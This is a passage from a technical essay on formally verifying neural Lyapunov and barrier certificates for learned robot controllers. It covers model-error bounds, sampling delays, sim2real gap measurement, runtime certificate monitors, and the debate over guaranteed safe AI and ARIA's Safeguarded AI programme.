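Verifiers are large programs, and a bug or floating-point error can make one accept an invalid certificate. Floating-point errors have already produced false proofs for image classifiers. The best protection is to check the proof with a second, much smaller program. A branch-and-bound verifier can save each box and its bound, and the small program can recompute every bound with safe rounding. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper on safety guarantees for AI systems, puts the size of a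 checker for formal proofs at a few hundred lines of human-written code. A certificate that took three million regions to verify needs three million checks, but each one is short. The verifier's correctness is the only one of the six premises that more computation can settle.

Premise 2 can fail at the edge of the region, where a trajectory may leave the states that the verifier covered, and in the excluded ball around the target. Suitable sublevel sets of V close both gaps. A third gap arises because the continuous-time conditions assume that the controller reacts at every instant, whereas a computer reads the state and holds one input for an interval T before reading it again.

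In the running example, the model is x' = 0.5x + u and the controller is u = -x. If the control input is held constant over intervals of length T, each interval multiplies the state by 2 - e^(T/2). For T = 0.01 the factor is 0.995, and the state converges almost exactly as in the proof. For T above 2.2 the factor is below -1, and the state oscillates with growing amplitude. V = x² satisfies the Lyapunov condition everywhere in both cases because the condition doesn't depend on T.

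Safety filters are more sensitive to T because they let the state approach the boundary. Suppose the driver keeps pushing outwards at x = 0.8 and the filter keeps applying the first input it computes. The state then crosses the boundary after 0.74 time units if γ = 1, and after 0.087 if γ = 10.

The engineer can treat the delay as one more error. While the computer holds an input for time T, the state moves at most T times its top speed, and the verified controller would have changed its output by at most its Lipschitz constant times that distance. With a top speed of 1.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, T = 0.01 adds 0.015 to ε. The certificate h = 1 - x² tolerates an error of 0.5, so this argument covers T up to 0.33. This bound is conservative, since the interval from -1 to 1 stays invariant for any T below 2.2.

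A discrete-time proof has the opposite gap, since it covers the sampled instants and not the motion between them. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in a step of 0.05 seconds, which is enough to pass through a pedestrian. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, close this gap for trajectories recorded at intervals. They tighten the condition on the rate of the barrier certificate B by

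d = t (M_f)(M_B L_f + M_f L_B),

where t is the longest interval between samples, M_f and M_B bound the lengths of f and ∇B, and L_f and L_B are their Lipschitz constants. The product limits how much the rate of B can change before the next sample. For B = x² and the closed loop x' = -0.5x on the interval from -1 to 1, d equals t, so samples 0.01 apart require a margin of 0.01.

### The error bound

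Without premise 3, the proof applies only to the learned model, not to the real system. When joint training fitted a slope of 0.9 to a system with slope 1.2, the verifier correctly proved that the model converged, but the real state moved away from the equilibrium.

Finite data alone cannot establish that the model is accurate everywhere. Suppose someone has measured the real rate of change at a million states, without noise, and the model matches every measurement. A second system could equal the first except in a narrow band between two neighbouring measurements, where the state gets stuck, as in the earlier band around x = 0.5. Both systems produce the same measurements, so a method that uses only the measurements must give the same answer for both. If that answer is that the model is accurate everywhere, it is wrong for at least one of them.

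Ruling out the second system requires an assumption about the real system, such as a Lipschitz constant or a complete list of terms. Statistical methods do not rule it out, but their guarantees still hold as long as the system seldom enters the band.

The proof moves the uncertainty to an assumption about the real system, which is usually easier to assess. For example, an engineer can use a pendulum's masses and motor limits to support the claim that its acceleration never changes by more than 33 per unit change in state, and a single recording with a steeper slope would refute it. Judging directly whether a neural controller converges from every starting state is much harder.

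Some ordinary machines violate the usual assumption that the dynamics are Lipschitz. Dry friction in a joint reverses direction abruptly when the velocity passes through zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists there. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, a paper on robot arms, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) list stick-slip friction and backlash (play between gears) among the effects that standard models handle badly. They learn these effects with a network and prove stability with a margin equal to the length of ∇V times the network's error. They bound that length at about 600 within a distance of 3 from the target, so an error of 0.01 could shift the rate of change of V by as much as 6. The theorem gives the accuracy the proof needs, but the engineer still has to bound the network's error.

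If the error bound ε holds on the whole set where h ≥ 0, for every input the controller can choose there, the certificate can use ε to show that the system stays in that set without circular reasoning. The state must reach the boundary before it can leave, and ε still holds there, so the robust condition prevents the exit. A bound that covers only the trajectories recorded so far does not support this argument.

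### Hidden variables and wrong readings

Premise 4 fails when the same state and input can lead to different motions. Suppose the motor in the running example needs time to deliver the commanded torque, with a time constant of 0.1. If the motor is at rest when x = 1, the state initially moves outwards at 0.5 whatever the controller commands, and it reaches about 1.015 before the motor catches up. The interval from -1 to 1 is not invariant, however short the time constant, because the motor's torque is a second state variable that the model lacks. A delay can also break the premise. If the controller acts on readings more than 1.21 time units old, the loop is unstable, even though every rate in the model is right.

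Cirrincione and Fagiolini mention two such hidden variables, elastic joints and friction that depends on past motion. Wear changes f itself, so an ε measured on a new machine may be too small a year later. The behavior of people around the system can change too. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver's intervention, but human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

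The engineer can add the missing variable to the state, which makes the verification problem larger, or count its effect as part of the error. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do the latter with a walking robot. They describe it by position and heading alone and compare this three-variable model with the full robot, including its legs and motors. The measured difference then includes the effect of everything the model omits, provided the measurements cover the hidden conditions that occur in use, such as a warm motor or a wet floor.

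Measurement errors affect the real system because the controller acts on the measured state. If the sensor reads 0.9 when x is really 1, the filter in the running example caps the input at -0.34 instead of -0.5, and the state moves outwards at a rate of 0.16. If the sensor always reads 0.1 too low and the driver keeps pushing, the state doesn't stop until it reaches 1.15. A filter that protects a smaller set, with h = 0.72 - x², keeps the state below 1 for every reading error up to 0.1, but it stops the driver at 0.85 when the sensor is accurate.

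This remedy needs a proven limit on the measurement error. For a position encoder on a joint, the manufacturer's tolerance may be enough. When a neural network estimates the state from camera images, the limit has to hold for every image the camera can produce, so the difficulty with premise 3 also applies to this second network.

### The controller on the machine

Engineers often change a controller after verification, for example by rounding its weights to fit a small processor or retuning a gain in the field. In the running example, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.4 turns the closed loop into x' = 0.1x, whose state leaves the safe set. If a controller uses a model that keeps learning while the machine runs, the controller also changes.

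Most of these changes are easy to prevent or detect, for example by comparing the deployed file with the verified one. Problems in the hardware are harder to deal with. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips they ran on. They cite a proposal for components, from sensors to processors, that have their own proofs and reveal any tampering.

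One margin can cover several small violations. In the running example, suppose the model error is at most 0.2, the reading error is at most 0.1, and the input updates every 0.01 time units. The state's speed is then at most 1.8, so holding the input between updates adds at most 0.018 to the error. The total of 0.318 is below the tolerance of 0.5, so the interval from -1 to 1 remains invariant. The motor lag exceeds this tolerance, because a motor that starts from rest delivers an input that is off by 1.

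### Four strengths of guarantee

Published guarantees differ mainly in how they deal with premise 3. Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe the method of Zhou and colleagues as a certified transfer to the true dynamics, but that description is accurate only if the Lipschitz constant is accurate. The table sorts some of the work by the assumptions each result needs to apply to a real system.

| Strength | What the real system must satisfy | Examples |
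|---|---|---|
| About the model only | equal the model | Dai and colleagues, a proof for dynamics given as a network; Manek and Kolter, convergence built into the model |
| Conditional on an assumed constant or form | obey the assumption everywhere in the region | Zhou and colleagues, a Lipschitz constant; Wooding and colleagues, a complete list of terms; Cirrincione and Fagiolini, a bound on the learned model's error |
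| With a stated probability | behave in future as it did in the samples | Akella and colleagues, the next one-step error; Rickard and colleagues, the next trajectory; Pan and colleagues, the next error in flight |
| Tested only | resemble the tests | So and colleagues, drone flights with an unverified barrier function; Taylor and colleagues, runs of a Segway |

Some results need assumptions about both the sampling distribution and the dynamics. Rickard and colleagues train B without a model, using trajectories from random starting states, and prove with a chosen confidence that B is valid for a new trajectory with at least a certain probability. The new starting state has to come from the same distribution, and the result covers a fixed time span. The margin d, which accounts for the time between samples, also requires Lipschitz constants, including one for the unknown dynamics.

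Testing is logically the weakest kind of evidence. Manganaris and colleagues rank falsification, the search for an input that makes the system fail, below verification because an unsuccessful search proves nothing. But a run on the real machine exercises all six premises at once. Although it covers only a few states, it doesn't need the possibly false assumptions that a proof uses to cover infinitely many. An engineer choosing between a drone whose conditional certificate relies on a guessed constant and one that has made a thousand uneventful flights in similar weather has good reason to prefer the second.

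### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

A certificate normally has to hold throughout a region, although the machine visits only a small part of it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, repeatedly check it only around the current state while the machine runs. The reduction in computation grows with the number of state variables. If a check needs a grid with 100 points along each axis, a region with six state variables requires 10¹² points, while a single trajectory requires about 100.

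Their monitor doesn't need to know the controller, only the limits on its inputs. After each observation it does the following:

1. It computes a cone, which contains every state that the system could reach within a fixed time under any allowed input.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, it reports no problem.
3. If it does, the monitor finds a piece of the boundary B = 0 by the same halving search that Ren and colleagues use for ReLU networks.
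4. It checks the barrier condition on the piece it has found and on neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If any piece fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The cone has to reach far enough ahead for the fail-safe to act on a warning. If the monitor observes the state every s seconds and takes up to s seconds to check it, each verdict has to remain valid until the next one arrives, which can be 2s seconds after the observation. The cone must therefore cover 2s seconds plus the time the fail-safe needs. With s = 0.1 and five seconds to stop, that is 5.2 seconds.

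Henzinger and colleagues compared the monitor with SEEV, a tool that checks the whole region in advance. They simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new input every 0.1 seconds.

| Certificate network | Check of the whole region | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
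| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 of 323 | 181 of 323 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average in every configuration. It also found violations of the certificate that SEEV had failed to verify or refute in two hours. The cone includes inputs that the controller would never choose, so a warning doesn't mean that the satellite was about to collide. Henzinger and colleagues note that a certificate with violations can still be good enough in the part of the space that the system visits. A longer horizon gives the fail-safe more time but stops more runs that would have ended well.

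The monitor makes premise 6 nearly unnecessary, since its result holds for any controller within the input limits. It still depends on premise 3, because the theorem assumes that the cone contains the true trajectory, and the monitor computes the cone from the model. If the real satellite's thrusters are stronger than the model's, the state can leave the cone. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor relies on the system model, and that a fail-safe may come too late if the system is already near the boundary.

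Premise 3 becomes easier to satisfy, because ε now has to hold only inside the current cone, and the engineer could enlarge the cone to allow for it. Each new observation also tests the model. If the state is outside the cone that the monitor computed a step earlier, one of the premises is false, and the machine can stop before anyone knows which. This check cannot detect model errors in regions the machine has not yet reached.

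### Measuring the gap

Akella and colleagues measured the model's error on hardware instead of assuming a bound on it. They used a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. For each sample, the robot moved to a random place and received a random command. They then recorded how far its position and heading after one model step were from the model's prediction.

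With confidence 1 - (1 - p)^N, the next difference exceeds the largest of N such differences with probability at most p. For the wheeled robots, the largest difference in 600 samples was 0.198, and that sample size gives a p of 0.5% at 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 samples was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples give a p of 3% at the same confidence.

They added random disturbances up to this size to the model and tried at least ten controllers in simulation, until one was safe with probability 99% at 95% confidence. The chosen controllers then steered the real robots past obstacles to their goals in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot, without tuning on the hardware.

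The results are encouraging, but the guarantee is weaker than it may appear, for several reasons:

- It concerns one step. The Robotarium model takes about 30 steps a second, so an error above 0.198 could occur every 6.6 seconds on average.
- The simulated disturbances are random and partly cancel, which a fixed model error does not.
- The confidence of 95% applies to one controller tested once. If someone tests ten inadequate controllers, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%.
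- The hardware runs are few. Forty successes exclude only failure rates above 7% at 95% confidence, and ten successes only those above 26%.

The measured gap, 0.198, is also large. The model robot moves at most 7 millimetres and turns at most 0.1 radians in one step, so the gap is nearly twice the largest change the model can predict. An earlier study of walking gaits, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), distinguished environments by their gaps, so a value measured on one floor may not hold on another.

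A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate bound for each state and input instead of a single bound for all of them, which lets the controller be less cautious where the model is good. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) computes such a function by comparing a simple model with a detailed simulator. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents it with a neural network and gives a guarantee for states without data. Both works bound the gap to a simulator, and both state that extending the bound to the real machine is an assumption.

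Both early versions treat the simulator as deterministic. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) tests a controller built on the 2024 function in a simulator with random effects such as sensor noise and imperfect actuators. In 1,000 runs from the same starting state, the simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, collided with an obstacle 44 times.

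Their new function bounds the difference between the model's next state and the average next state in the simulator. They estimate each average from 1,000 repetitions and add margins for sampling error and for the states between samples. The bound holds with probability at least 95.95%, and the controller that uses it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. For a simulated pendulum, the bound holds with probability at least 93.8%.

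The guarantee covers the average trajectory, which can be safe when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average trajectory goes down the middle. The guarantee also depends on Lipschitz constants that Sangeerth and colleagues estimated from data, and such estimates can be too low.

The printed bound allows a position error of about 0.112 in every 0.01-second step, but the robot can move only 0.01 in that time. An error as large as the bound allows, always in the same direction, would overpower any controller, so the bound as printed cannot guarantee the 1,000 safe runs. The runs are good evidence from testing in a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

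### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers who work on AI systems in general also disagree about how far a proof about a model applies to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI by three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a robot, a learned dynamics model, a barrier function's safe set and a program such as alpha-beta-CROWN fill these roles. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Alessandro Abate, who co-developed Fossil and the neural abstractions of known equations.

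They begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They then compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They conclude that developers of high-risk systems should have to show quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do.

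"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by the safety that each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. On these scales, the verifiers for neural certificates already rank high, while most learned dynamics models are near the bottom. Neural abstractions come closer to level 4, but they need equations that are already trusted.

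Sceptics object that the world may be too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies, the first of which is that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. In their example, a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step supports a guarantee of (1 - ε)ⁿ over n steps. The formula is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which take ten seconds for a robot that acts 100 times a second. Keeping it at 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an error probability of about 0.001% per step.

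They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Control theory gives a reason to doubt this, because feedback can succeed without an accurate model. In the running example, the controller u = -x works for every real slope below 1, so its success is weak evidence about the real slope. Singh and colleagues made the related point that, for robots, a model far from the true dynamics can yield a better controller. A capable system might therefore succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, without containing a model that anyone could verify.

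Their last reply, the most convincing of the three, is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The six premises above are easier to criticise than an engineer's general confidence, and inferring safety from the autonomous car's million miles relies on an unstated assumption about other drivers. But the reply does not show that the explicit beliefs are true, or that a group with limited time should improve its model instead of running more tests.

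Human behaviour is the hardest part of such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. This is the robust condition with human behaviour in place of model error, and it has the same drawback of ruling out too many actions. A car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does can hardly drive past one. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws alone.

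A proposed compromise for autonomous vehicles, close to that of Henzinger and colleagues, uses monitors to check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has to meet fewer safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. In rain that the model does not cover, for example, the backup might only have to stop the car safely.

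The largest public test of the idea, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis by Ammann, describes the original aim of early 2024 as showing that frontier AI could deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical domains. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning for this work because it would probably have chosen none of the applicants. It now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon without its help.

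This was a judgement about who should build the AI, and it does not address the objection about world models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out the new plan, which centres on an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme still aims at physical systems as well as software, but its 2026 call asks teams for security-critical software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

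Software is the easier case because the rules of a programming language define what a program does, so nobody has to estimate ε from recordings, and the program's state is complete and can be read exactly. The guarantee still depends on the proof checker being correct, the specification matching what people want, and the hardware running the code correctly. Success with software would show that AI can make proofs easy to produce, which would help with premises 1 and 2 for a robot, but it would provide little evidence about whether the robot's model is right.
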